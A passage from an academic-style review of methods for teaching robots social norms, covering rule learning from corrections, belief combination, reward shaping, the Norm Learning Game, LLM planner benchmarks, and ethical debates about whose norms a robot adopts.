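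Their more general objection is that a robot trained in any of these ways does not represent norms at all. If a nurse asks why it waited outside a room, it can report only that waiting had the highest value, which might reflect a norm, a copied habit or the ease of standing still. It also cannot detect that two norms conflict. Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz tried to fix this with algorithms that infer explicit rules from observed behaviour.

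### Learning rules from corrections

A house-cleaning robot picks up a mug, and someone calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, point out that the robot has received three pieces of information. The mug belongs to Casey, the robot must not pick up this mug, and the reason is that it belongs to Casey. Their system stores the three separately, as a probable owner, a permission for one object and a general rule such as

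forbid trash if ownedBy any

where "any" means any person the robot knows about. Because the robot is seldom sure who owns a thing, a rule applies to a degree. If the robot is 75 per cent sure that a wallet is Alexis's, the rule against throwing away owned objects applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75, and the robot obeys if this exceeds a threshold that the user has set.

The system uses rule induction to infer general rules from particular corrections. Suppose a user forbids it to throw away a red block that belongs to her. It begins with a rule that forbids throwing away anything, then adds conditions and keeps the version that covers the fewest permitted objects. If it already has permission to throw away another red block, which nobody owns, it keeps the condition "if owned" rather than "if red", because "if red" would also cover the permitted block. When a user later permits an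 action that a rule forbids, the system searches for a narrower description of the exception and subtracts it from the rule.

People can also give the system a rule directly, but it assumes that they leave out conditions. "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but almost never means "don't touch anybody's stuff". So the system will narrow a rule it is given but will not widen it.

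Rules also help the robot to discover owners. If it knows that it must not throw away owned objects, and a user stops it from throwing away a cup, the cup probably has an owner. Tan and his co-authors use Bayes' rule for this:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

In an invented case with one possible owner, the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.3 that the cup is hers. If ownership is the only ground for forbidding the action, P(forbidden) is also 0.3, so the updated probability is 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 and the robot becomes certain that she owns the cup. If another rule forbids the robot to throw away red things and the cup is red, P(forbidden) is 1 and the probability that she owns it stays at 0.3, because the colour already explains the prohibition.

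A correction can therefore mean that the robot is wrong about a rule or about who owns an object. The system revises its rules only when more than 10 per cent of the permissions it has received conflict with them. Otherwise it keeps the rules and changes its beliefs about ownership. If a household had just relaxed or tightened a rule, the robot would at first mistake the change for information about who owned what.

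Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks, three people and three rules. When it had the owner and permissions for every block, the rules it learned predicted permissions with 99.5 per cent accuracy. When it had permissions for only a quarter of the blocks and ownership was uncertain, accuracy fell to 76.1 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for a system that treated everything as allowed. The rules it learned from little or unreliable information often differed a lot in meaning from the real ones, even when they predicted many permissions correctly. In another test, the simulated robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and a teacher corrected each error. The robot made 6.32 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a system that learned nothing.

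The system also ran on Baxter, a two-armed robot. After one reprimand ("No Baxter, that's mine!"), Baxter left the user's other red objects alone, and it refused when a second man asked it to throw one of them away. When he then claimed that the object was his alone, Baxter threw it away. The robot had learned a norm about property but could not judge whether a claim of ownership was honest. The system also represents only prohibitions on the robot's own actions and cannot settle conflicts between norms.

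### Weighing what people say

People contradict each other about norms, so a robot that learns from what they say must combine conflicting statements. Several groups use Dempster-Shafer theory, which resembles ordinary probability but lets a robot leave part of its belief unassigned. The robot can then distinguish having heard nothing about a norm from having heard equally strong evidence on both sides.

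*Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) uses the theory in the design of a kitchen robot. The robot's user wants something to cut a tomato with. The robot assigns 0.95 to the object it sees having a sharp edge, 1 to being in a kitchen, and 0.8 to the rule that sharp objects in kitchens are for cutting. Multiplying these (0.95 × 1 × 0.8) gives support of at least 0.76 for the conclusion that the knife is suitable, and the robot has no evidence against it. It uses similar rules to decide to hold the knife by the blade and offer the handle.

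Before approaching the user with the knife, the robot compares its plan with situations in its memory. The nearest match is an attack from behind with a baseball bat, because both involve approaching someone without warning while holding a possible weapon. When the robot changes the plan so that it speaks first, the nearest match becomes a cook warning others that he is passing with a hot saucepan. In this proof of concept, the designers supplied the rules and the remembered situations, so it shows how a robot might apply norms rather than learn them.

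Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, used the theory for learning. Their program reads English sentences and extracts a behaviour, a context and either an evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible) or a frequency. It places 0.9 of its belief in what each sentence expresses and leaves 0.1 unassigned. Suppose a bus driver tells it, "You may eat on the bus", and a friend then tells it, "You should not eat on the bus." The program multiplies the two sets of beliefs:

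- optional from the driver, impermissible from the friend: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, a contradiction
- optional from the driver, unassigned from the friend: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- unassigned from the driver, impermissible from the friend: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- unassigned from both: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

It discards the contradiction and divides each remaining value by their total, 0.19. That leaves about 0.47 for optional, 0.47 for impermissible and 0.05 unassigned. If the friend had agreed with the driver, optional would have received 0.99. Olson and Forbus extend the example to five statements, of which two support optional, two impermissible and one obligatory. Optional and impermissible then end with roughly 0.48 each, and less than 0.01 remains unassigned. The program accepts an answer only if its value reaches 0.9, so it accepts none here, but it has recorded that people are divided.

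That record would be valuable on a hospital ward, where a robot could ask the staff about a disputed norm instead of adopting whichever version it heard last. The program's weighting of evidence is cruder. It gives the driver, who presumably knows the rules of the bus, no more weight than a passing stranger, and it treats two friends who repeat the same rumour as independent witnesses. Olson and Forbus designed the program so that it could later weigh different sorts of evidence differently.

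Its other advantage is that it separates what people do from what they demand. From "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal" it learns that stealing is impermissible and that people sometimes do it. Malle's definition requires a norm to have both demand and compliance, whereas Olson and Forbus allow a norm to have only one. Their program correctly answered all 94 test questions about its training sentences. This tested whether the program had understood its teachers and, as Olson and Forbus say, not whether the norms were desirable.

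### A prior from children's stories

*Goofus & Gallant* is a comic strip, published in an American children's magazine since 1940, in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from the strips, replaced the two names with pronouns and trained language models to classify which boy's behaviour each sentence described. The best model's labels matched the cartoonists' for about nine in ten sentences it had not seen before.

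*Learning Norms from Stories* proposed using this model as a prior, a bias an agent has towards some actions before it learns anything from its surroundings. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) put the idea into practice by giving a reinforcement learner two separate sources of reward, one for completing its task and one for acting as the prior recommends. The designer can then concentrate on the task and leave normal conduct to the prior.

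Stories partly solve the problem of learning prohibitions. Goofus does what well-behaved people do not do, so a machine can read about violations that it would rarely witness, and nobody has to suffer them. But the norms it learns are very coarse. The classifier labels a sentence normative or non-normative, without specifying the norm's deontic force or the community that holds it. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect American values, and they used only strips from 1995 to 2017 because conventions had changed so much since 1940.

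*Learning Norms from Stories* defines a value-aligned agent as one that can pursue only goals and activities that benefit humans, but trains its model on what society expects. Most of what Gallant does is probably both beneficial and expected, although Frazier and his co-authors grant that non-normative behaviour has some value.

### Turning norms into rewards

An engineer who already knows the norms still has to get a robot to follow them. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) did this in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* by converting norms into rewards automatically. The engineer first describes an "institution", such as a store, in terms of roles, actions, artefacts and norms. In a store, a buyer must take the goods, must pay at the place for paying, and must take the goods before paying. The engineer then links these abstract terms to a particular setting, where the buyer might be a simulated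 robot called Robby and the goods a battery. As Robby moves about, the program checks whether he has fulfilled each norm, violated it or done neither, and converts the results into rewards.

In the simplest version, Robby received a reward only after fulfilling every norm. This worked in a store with three items. In a store with 13 items, he failed in almost all of the ten training runs because he rarely completed the whole sequence by chance. He succeeded in almost all runs when he perceived the store mainly through the abstract categories, which reduced his input from 162 numbers to 39.

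Partial rewards also helped, but they had to stop after a violation. Otherwise a robot that broke one rule about the order of events could keep collecting rewards for obeying the others, and might learn to do so. In a version with five norms, Robby earned 0.2 for each norm he fulfilled, another 1 for fulfilling all five, and nothing more once he had broken one. Since each norm earned the same amount, a norm against blocking the aisle would have counted for as much as the norm against stealing, and nothing in his training corresponded to deontic force.

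Robby could also buy a drill without further training when the engineer made the drill the "goods". Tomic and colleagues then transferred what Robby had learned to Forky, a simulated factory robot that had to lift a box from a conveyor belt and leave it at a hatch. They linked "buyer" to Forky and "pay" to leaving the box, and Forky managed the task in most episodes. The transfer worked because fetching and delivering a box follows the same pattern as shopping. This is useful to engineers, but it suggests that Robby had learned a sequence of actions, and that only the people who wrote the norms had any idea of property or fair exchange.

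### The Norm Learning Game

Malle and colleagues combine several of these methods. Researchers first use surveys, training manuals and interviews to compile a starting norm base, the set of norms a robot has before it learns from users. A program with this norm base then plays the Norm Learning Game with members of the community where the robot will work.

A human teacher describes a situation to the program in words, for example that it is at the front desk and the supervising nurse wants medicine taken to Ms Jones's room. The program proposes a series of actions, and the teacher corrects its mistakes. If it has misjudged the context, the teacher names the right one. It may also have overlooked a norm, such as asking the chief physician's permission before picking up pain medication. Or it may have the forces of two norms in the wrong order, and so walk through an open door before announcing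 itself. In that case it adjusts the forces but keeps both actions among its norms for that context. Later versions of this training would take place in virtual reality, and the physical robot would enter the hospital only once the program was reliable.

Nobody gets hurt in the game, so the program can propose forbidden actions and learn from the reaction. It could not get this evidence about prohibitions by watching a well-run ward. The program can also compare many teachers' answers, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification. Malle and his co-authors hope this will lead teachers to notice biases in their own norms and perhaps discuss them with the community.

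Of the methods in this section, this one gives people the most natural occasion to question a norm before a robot adopts it. But the program can point out only inconsistencies. If all the teachers spoke more curtly to patients with a foreign accent, and all wanted the robot to do the same, their answers would agree and the program would not flag the norm. As of 2020, no one had fully tested the procedure.

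### Choosing when norms conflict

A robot that plans by ordinary rewards is interested only in where its actions lead. If it delivers a message bluntly or politely, the message arrives either way. Malle and colleagues therefore attach value to actions themselves, and they express the robot's practical aims in the same units as its norms. "Be efficient" becomes a mild prescription with a force of, say, 0.3, which the robot can compare with "be polite". The robot pays a cost for each norm it breaks and receives nothing for those it keeps, since otherwise it could earn endless rewards for all the objects it was not crashing into. It chooses the action with the lowest total cost:

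cost(a) = sum of |D_f| over the norms that action a breaks

Suppose a nurse robot brings medicine to a room and finds a doctor talking to the patient. The 0.3 used here for efficiency is an illustrative value from Malle and colleagues, and the other forces are invented. Entering at once breaks "announce yourself" (0.5) and "do not interrupt" (-0.6), a total of 1.1 ignoring signs. Waiting breaks only "be efficient" (0.3), so the robot waits. If the medicine is urgent, waiting also breaks "deliver urgent medicine on time" (0.9), which raises its total to 1.2, so the robot goes in.

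| Action | Cost with ordinary medicine | Cost with urgent medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter at once, unannounced | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Wait outside | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Announce itself, then enter | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last row is the sensible solution, which carries a much lower penalty than barging in because it breaks only the norm against interrupting. The robot will find it only if its planner considers it, so a robot with a poor list of options could minimise violations and still behave badly.

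The choice between the first two actions is also less secure than it looks from the figures. If the staff demanded a little more strongly that nobody interrupt a doctor, with a force of -0.75, the penalty for entering would be 1.25 and the robot would wait in the corridor with the urgent medicine. The result also depends on counting the delay twice, once as inefficiency and once as lateness. If an engineer thought that the norm about urgent medicine replaced the general one, the penalty for waiting would be 0.9, and the robot would wait. So the robot's decision can depend on how an engineer divides up the norms, even when everyone agrees about what people on the ward want.

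Adding the forces requires knowing how much more one norm matters than another, but a teacher in the Norm Learning Game may say only that announcing oneself matters more than entering promptly. Adding also lets four trivial norms at 0.3 each, which total 1.2, outweigh one serious norm at 0.9. This may be right for some norms but is plainly wrong for others. A robot that instead avoided the single worst violation would protect the serious norm but disregard any number of smaller ones. The tuple does not determine which rule is better.

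Kasenberg and Scheutz refined the calculation with an algorithm that, as Malle and colleagues describe it, penalises a violation more the longer it lasts. A robot with ordinary medicine would then wait politely at first, but would eventually go in as the penalty for waiting grew. Malle and colleagues also suggest a threshold of deontic force, for instance 0.5, below which a robot must consult a supervisor before trading one norm against another. This would reduce the risk of bad trade-offs, although in the corridor it might mean interrupting somebody else.

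### Language models and vision

In 2019 Malle and colleagues judged that artificial agents were not then capable of sophisticated scene understanding. Programs could classify objects, but they could not recognise the relations that define a context, such as a person in a certain role doing something in a certain place. So in the first version of the Norm Learning Game, a teacher had to tell the program where it was.

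Vision-language models have since made this judgement out of date. Such a model combines a language model with an image encoder, so it can describe in sentences who is in a scene and what they seem to be doing. *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots* (2025) argued that these models are general enough to handle the wide range of visual information that autonomous social robots encounter in social situations. *The World According to a Social Robot* (2026) used a language model from the company Mistral AI to run conversations on Pepper, a humanoid robot, and examined how adding vision affected them. The visual information is meant to help the robot classify its context correctly. The study also considers whether processing images delays the robot's replies, which matters because a long silence after bad news could seem rude.

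A model may still miss small cues in an image, such as a sign of what someone is about to do. *Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots* (2026) notes that the usual way of encoding an image is not designed to pick out such cues. Its method feeds information from the language model back into the vision encoder, which then processes the image again in light of the question. The paper reports consistent improvements over strong baselines in navigation, scene understanding and the recognition of human intentions.

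These robots get most of their norms from a language model, which learned them from enormous quantities of text before the robot met anyone. A designer or user can add more in the instructions. Engineers no longer have to write each norm as a tuple, but they also cannot look one up. The model can usually state a norm when asked, which partly answers the complaint that learning machines cannot express what they have learned. However, this does not guarantee that it will act on the norm when nobody mentions it.

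*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models planning a robot's actions follow social norms that their instructions do not mention. It uses 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, the robot receives an ordinary goal, sees its surroundings from its own viewpoint, and can reach the goal either while respecting a norm or by breaking it. For example, it might have to cross a road that has a pedestrian crossing nearby, or fetch an object that belongs to someone else. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned the robot's actions, and separate programs checked whether each plan reached the goal and whether it followed the norm at every step.

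In 1,650 trials, the planners reached the goal 67.4 per cent of the time and followed the norm 24.7 per cent of the time. They therefore reached the goal while breaking the norm in at least 42.7 per cent of trials, or about 700.

Ignorance of the norms does not explain most of these failures. The planners complied more often when the instructions named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and more often still when the instructions stated the specific rule. Zhao and colleagues then tested different kinds of help on Gemini 3 Pro. A description of the relevant objects and people, with no norm in it, helped more than the five most relevant entries from an index based on NormBank, a collection of 150,000 norms. Short cues from NormPredictor, a model they trained to suggest which norm might apply given the scene and the goal, also helped more than the entries.

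The weak point is therefore activation, the step at which a robot recognises that a norm it knows applies to what it sees. Malle and colleagues had expected this step to be hard, but they thought the difficulty would be in perceiving the scene at all. Given the 24.7 per cent figure, training the robot to notice whose cup is on the table would probably help more than giving it a longer list of norms.

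As the prompts became more explicit, the planners overlooked fewer norms, and a larger share of the remaining failures involved a trade-off between the goal and the norm. A prompt can include a norm without specifying how much weight the planner should give it. Deontic force was meant to supply that weight.

The results concern three models tested in a simulator. Perception was easier than in a real house because the simulator also supplied an image in which every object had an identifier, and the planners chose among high-level actions without having to control a body. Zhao and colleagues also made sure that every scene had a solution that satisfied both the goal and the norm, so a planner could get a perfect score without ever deciding which of two norms to break, as the robot in the hospital corridor must.

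## Whose norms the robot is given

Zhao and colleagues decided in advance which norm applied in each of their scenes, so they could mark every plan right or wrong. A hospital that buys a robot doesn't have these answers in advance, so someone has to find out what people there expect. That means choosing whom to ask, what to ask them and what to do when they disagree. Malle's tuple has an entry for the community that holds a norm, but an engineer still has to decide who belongs to that community.

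### Collecting norms with pictures

In 2020, Malle and colleagues tried two ways of collecting norms. In the first study, 80 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, each looked at four of eight pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach and a boardroom. They had up to 60 seconds per picture to type actions. Some workers listed what one is "supposed to do here" and others what one is "not allowed to do here". Two assistants grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "read" and "read a book", and the researchers ranked the ten most common norms of each type for each scene.

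Of the 80 top prescriptions, 70 (87.5 per cent) appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 top prohibitions (46 per cent). A robot therefore needs a new list of things to do in almost every setting, though some prohibitions will apply in more than one.

On average, 77 per cent of the workers typed the most common prescription for a scene, but agreement fell quickly further down the list. Malle and his co-authors suspected that the task hid some agreement, since a worker with a minute to type may leave out a norm that she would accept if she saw it. In a second study they showed 100 people 14 actions for each of four scenes, seven from that scene's list and seven from the lists for other scenes, and asked whether each action was a norm there. Nearly everyone recognised a scene's own prescriptions, but they recognised its prohibitions more slowly and less reliably. They also accepted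 about half of the prescriptions from other scenes. Some of these may have applied, but people may also say yes easily when a researcher suggests a norm.

The two studies show that people can produce norms on request and that their answers depend heavily on the setting, but they reveal much less about whose norms these are. Malle and colleagues do not report the workers' ages, nationalities or religions. With 80 workers, two kinds of question and four pictures each, an average of at most 20 people contributed to each list. If one person in ten belongs to a minority with its own customs, a random sample of 20 people has a chance of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of including nobody from that minority.

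A larger sample would make this less likely, but a top-ten list would still usually omit the minority's norms. A norm typed by every member of the minority and nobody else would score 10 per cent, while even the norms in tenth place averaged 15 per cent or more.

The second study also measured a norm's prevalence by the share of people who said it applied, but the share who follow it can be very different. Nine in ten visitors may agree that people should clean their hands when they enter a ward, while half of them do not do so themselves. Neither study included a question about whether participants thought the norms were good.

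Malle and his co-authors used Mechanical Turk to test a method, and did not propose giving the resulting list of norms to a nurse robot on a ward. Their full procedure collects norms from the community where the robot will work, which answers the complaint about anonymous online workers. But a hospital that asked its own staff and patients, and kept only the most common answers, would lose minority norms in the same way.

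### The receptionist and the covered face

Critics of norm-compliant robots warn of norm bias. People often fail to notice that their own way of doing things is only a local custom. For example, a British visitor to the Netherlands may hold out her hand to a Dutch friend who is leaning in to kiss her three times. The critics imagine a company in western Europe that asks people in the service industry how a receptionist robot should behave. They tell the company that visitors should remove sunglasses and scarves that cover their faces, so the robot politely asks visitors to do this. The critics say Muslim women who wear a hijab would have reason to object.

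The example doesn't quite work, because a hijab covers the hair and neck but leaves the face visible. A robot that applied the norm correctly would ask nothing of a woman wearing one, and if it mistook her headscarf for a winter scarf, the fault would be in its vision. A niqab covers most of the face, so a robot could apply the norm exactly as its designers intended and still treat a woman wearing one worse than other visitors.

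Even then, the norm itself may not be biased. Many receptionists who would ask a man to take off his sunglasses would never ask a woman to take off her niqab. Their norm has an exception, but they might not mention it to an interviewer, since people usually leave out most of a norm's conditions. The company could correct this by asking receptionists whether they would make any exceptions. But if they would ask the woman in the niqab too, the norm is biased, and more careful interviews would only record the bias more accurately.

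A defender of norm learning can reply that a norm always belongs to a particular community, so a robot should learn the norms of the place where it works. This solves the problem of greetings, since a robot in Utrecht would learn Dutch ones. It helps less at a reception desk that serves people from many communities. If the robot kept separate norms for Muslim visitors, it would have to guess people's religion from their appearance, and that could be more insulting than the original request.

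The company could drop the request. The robot has no scarf to take off, so it is enforcing a norm on other people rather than following one. Designers could avoid many such cases by having robots apply norms only to their own conduct, but they would still need to decide how a robot should greet people or how close it should stand.

### Experts who choose for users

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. The critics see a risk of this when designers let experts or selected stakeholders decide which norms a robot will uphold. They compare it to preventing a student from taking a philosophy degree because academic jobs are scarce. Even if she ended up happier, someone else would have made a decision that was hers to make. Their main example is a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. They argue that swearing, apart from slurs and hate speech,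 harms nobody, and that adults in a liberal society may do as they please as long as they don't harm others.

The robot imposes a norm on its user, but whether this is paternalism depends on the reason for the norm. A company would be more likely to ban swearing to protect its reputation, or to spare other people in the room, than to improve the user. The ban is also only a small inconvenience to the user, who can repeat the command politely, whereas the student loses a career.

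The critics' medical example is stronger. A robot standing in for a doctor or nurse might order patients to lose weight without their consent. The motive is the patient's own good, and a patient in a hospital bed cannot walk away. A human doctor may also recommend losing weight, but advice leaves the decision with the patient. The robot would go beyond advice if it kept pressing her after she had said no, or refused to bring her pudding.

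If the objection applied to every norm that users had not chosen, no robot could meet it, because a robot needs some norms before any user has told it anything. Some norms also protect other people. A patient, for example, should not be able to turn off the rule that stops the robot from reading her neighbour's medical notes aloud. The critics' liberal principle suggests letting experts fix the norms that prevent harm to others and letting users change the ones that affect only themselves. Some norms will be hard to classify, but a hospital could sort most of them before the robot arrived.

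### Letting the majority decide

Users could choose all the norms themselves, by voting, answering surveys or correcting the robot as it works. The critics object that this risks a tyranny of the majority. In *Democracy in America* (1835), the French thinker Alexis de Tocqueville observed that democracies often legitimise what the majority wants and disregard everyone else. John Stuart Mill added that popular opinions are often "dead dogmas", accepted because hardly anyone questions them. The critics suggest that shaking hands may be one. It spreads germs and makes people touch strangers, but survives because most people consider it proper.

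Their most serious examples are racial segregation, which white Americans generally supported for much of the country's history, and the exclusion of women from voting. Both show that a widely supported norm can do terrible harm. A robot that learned social norms in a segregated town would have learned to turn Black customers away, and its teachers would have praised it.

The examples are less convincing as evidence against majority rule. Southern states prevented most Black citizens from voting during segregation, and women could not vote on women's suffrage. The people these norms harmed had little or no say in them, so much of the fault lay in who could vote. A hospital choosing norms for its robot can avoid this mistake by asking patients and cleaners as well as doctors. But including a small minority may not change the result.

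Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 people whether its staff should call patients by their first names. Of these, 900 belong to a majority in which 85 per cent endorse the norm. The other 100 belong to a minority that considers it disrespectful to call an older person by her first name, and only 10 per cent of them endorse it. The number in favour is

0.85 × 900 + 0.10 × 100 = 765 + 10 = 775

When all the answers are pooled, 77.5 per cent accept the use of first names, so the robot learns a firm norm and calls everyone by their first name. Nine in ten people in the minority reject that norm, even though the hospital asked all of them and gave every answer equal weight.

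Requiring a larger majority would not protect a minority. If the minority makes up a share *m* of the population and everyone else endorses a norm, pooled support will be at least 1 − *m*, even if the entire minority rejects it. With a minority of 10 per cent, a norm could reach 90 per cent support without any of the minority endorsing it. Raising the threshold to 95 per cent would prevent this, but would also allow any 51 people in the hospital to block a useful norm.

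Some learning methods hide disagreement even more thoroughly. Olson and Forbus's program, which combines what different people tell it, recorded a disagreement when two people supported each side. If a third person joins one side, the program's belief in that side rises to about 0.91, above its threshold of 0.9, so it would treat a norm that three out of five people support as settled. Each extra statement reduces the weight of the opposing view roughly tenfold, so with 775 statements on one side and 225 on the other, the program's belief in the majority view would be very close to 1.

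The critics also mention the Brexit referendum, in which 51.89 per cent of voters chose to leave the European Union and the rest had to accept the result. That decision had to be the same for the whole country, whereas a robot can call one patient Maria and the next Mrs Okafor. The robot needs a single rule only for decisions that affect people jointly, such as whether to play music in the day room, and the critics' objection fully applies to those.

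### Keeping the disagreement in the data

The hospital could keep a separate record for each group. The robot would then use first names with the majority, where 85 per cent endorse them, and surnames with the minority, where only 10 per cent endorse first names. If people want for themselves what they endorse for others, the robot addresses 225 people in a way they dislike under the pooled norm, and 145 with separate records (135 in the majority and 10 in the minority). It would also have to know which group each patient belongs to. The robot could avoid displeasing anyone by asking patients what they would like to be called. Recording the disagreement is therefore useful mainly because it shows where the robot ought to ask.

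Asking works less well when a norm affects several people at once. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, consider how harshly a robot should respond when someone breaks a norm. Their model weighs the moral benefit of a response against the embarrassment it causes. In its simplest form, the moral benefit for each person present is

|S_a − S_i| − |S_a − S_c|

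where S_a is the actual severity of the violation, S_i is how severe that person thinks it is, and S_c is the severity that the robot's words convey.

Suppose patients on a ward are expected to have no more than two visitors at a time, and eight members of one family arrive because they consider it a duty to visit together. The robot has learned from pooled data that this is a fairly serious violation, with a severity of 0.7, but the family would rate it 0.1. A reproach that conveys a severity of 0.7 has a moral benefit of 0.6 for each relative, but only 0.1 for a nurse who rates the violation 0.8. The robot therefore scores highest by correcting the people who disagree most with the pooled figure, because the model treats their view as a misconception. Embarrassing the family would lower the total score, but their disagreement would still count as an error.

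Wen and Williams call the model naive and admit that it assumes the robot already knows the norms. They write that it is an open question where those norms should come from. They suggest using participatory design, in which the people who will live with a technology help to design it, to find out which norms particular communities would follow in different situations, but they do not test this.

Participatory design has a clear advantage over a yes-or-no key because people can give their reasons. The family could explain why they come together, and the nurses could explain that eight visitors keep the next patient awake. They might agree to use the day room, an option that no survey about visitor numbers would have offered. But somebody still has to choose the participants, and ten people in a meeting of a hundred can lose an argument as easily as a vote. Wen and Williams also want robots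 to seek common ground in some cases and preserve differences in others, and the designers would first have to work out when to do each.

*The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) offers one set of guidelines for weighing people's moral judgements. Researchers can give some initial weight to a moral judgement that a group widely shares, if it is robust and responds to reasons. They can give less weight to judgements that change with irrelevant details, such as the wording of a question. When groups disagree because they hold different but reasonable ethical commitments, researchers can give their views comparable weight.

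Under these guidelines, both customs for addressing patients would count, even though more than three times as many people endorse first names as reject them. Support for segregation would not count, because it does not rest on a reasonable commitment. Ethical argument is needed to establish this, since a survey of a segregated town would not have shown it. Reinecke and colleagues accept this, and write that data can inform ethical conclusions but cannot determine them alone.

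### Whether people want robots to follow human norms

The Mechanical Turk workers typed what "one" is supposed to do in a restaurant or a library, presumably with people in mind. Designers who give a robot these norms assume that people would demand the same of a machine. Psychologists have tested this assumption mainly with moral dilemmas.

In a common version of the trolley problem, a train that has lost its brakes will crash and kill the four miners aboard unless someone switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner. The decision falls to either a repairman or an advanced robot. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* summarises the early American research as showing that people expect machines, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save four, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. When Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalysed the 2015 data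 in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, 73.5 per cent of participants had considered switching the train permissible for the robot and 65.4 per cent for the human. If people made no distinction, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 36 times in 100. Komatsu and his co-authors add that later American replications found no difference in the norms applied to robots and humans.

Komatsu and colleagues then ran a harsher version in both countries, in which the agent could save the four only by opening a chute through which another miner would fall to his death. Americans again judged the robot and the human similarly, with 54.8 per cent permitting the robot to do it and 56.8 per cent the human. In Japan, 50.6 per cent permitted the robot to do it but only 39.7 per cent the human. The researchers had predicted such a gap. People in Japan tend to keep the same relationships throughout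 their lives, which may make them reluctant to let one person sacrifice another, and this reluctance would not extend to robots. But the Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were online workers with an average age of nearly 37, so age or education may explain part of the difference between the countries.

Blame was more consistent. Across the two countries, participants blamed the robot and the human about equally for opening the chute, but they blamed the robot more for doing nothing, with average ratings of 23.7 for the robot and 14.3 for the human. People may therefore hold a robot to the same norm as a human and still respond more harshly when it breaks the norm. The type of robot may matter too. In *Which robot am I thinking about?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) found a similar asymmetry in blame and reported that the robot people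 had in mind appeared to be a mechanical one, so a hospital cannot assume that its patients would judge a robot with a human face the same way.

The answers also change when a question mentions the people behind the machine. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 American adults the runaway-train story and varied whose decision they judged.

| Whose decision participants judged | Permissible to switch the train | Should switch the train |
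|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot much alike, but were stricter when the story mentioned the engineers. The largest gap, 13.4 percentage points, is between what the robot should do and what the engineers should program it to do, although both questions concern the same robot at the same switch. A designer could therefore collect different norms for the same action depending on how she phrased the question. Chen and Xie argue that it is unclear which of these judgements a machine should match. Their result comes from one dilemma in one country, and a majority approved of using the switch in every version. The result may not apply to everyday manners, where people have less reason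 to think about engineers.

According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision from a machine, even when the circumstances and consequences are identical. They don't object to every decision a machine makes, since they allow both human and robot nurses to disobey orders that might violate a patient's autonomy. A robot that copied everything a good nurse is allowed to do would therefore do at least one thing that people would not accept from a robot.

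No simple rule accounts for all these differences. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. But people consider more than the number of lives saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, found that people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of blame in the United States, Japan and Germany, calls the earlier evidence mixed and strongly dependent on context.

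Norms may also differ between ordinary relationships. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation (2025)* describes a model in which each type of relationship has its own combination of norms about care, hierarchy, transaction and mating. These norms can require or forbid behaviour, and they vary in strength. Americans, for example, expect siblings to care for each other a great deal and keep little track of what they owe each other. They expect less care and more hierarchy between a boss and an employee.

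Reinecke and colleagues explain why these patterns may change when one party is an AI. Friends are supposed to meet each other's needs, but the researchers assume AI systems have none. Fair exchange requires that both sides can benefit, but when a user does something for a companion robot, the company that sells it may benefit instead. They propose asking people matched questions, such as how important it is for a human teacher, or an AI teacher, to encourage a student. They would also ask how the student should behave towards each.

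Malle and colleagues could adapt their picture studies for the same purpose. They already define a context as a scene where someone has a particular role, such as a waitress in a restaurant, so they could put a robot in the picture and ask what it is supposed to do there. The hospital could then ask patients about the robot's manners as well as the nurses', since a patient who likes a nurse to use her first name may not want a robot to do so.

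## Norms that people follow without endorsing them

A hospital that asks patients and nurses how a robot should behave will learn something only if they say what they think, and people often keep quiet when they believe everyone else disagrees with them. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe the others accept it. They follow the norm and speak well of it, which makes it seem even more popular. Critics of norm-compliant robots argue that a robot that learns from such a group will adopt norms that many members wish they could drop.

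### Student drinking and racial segregation

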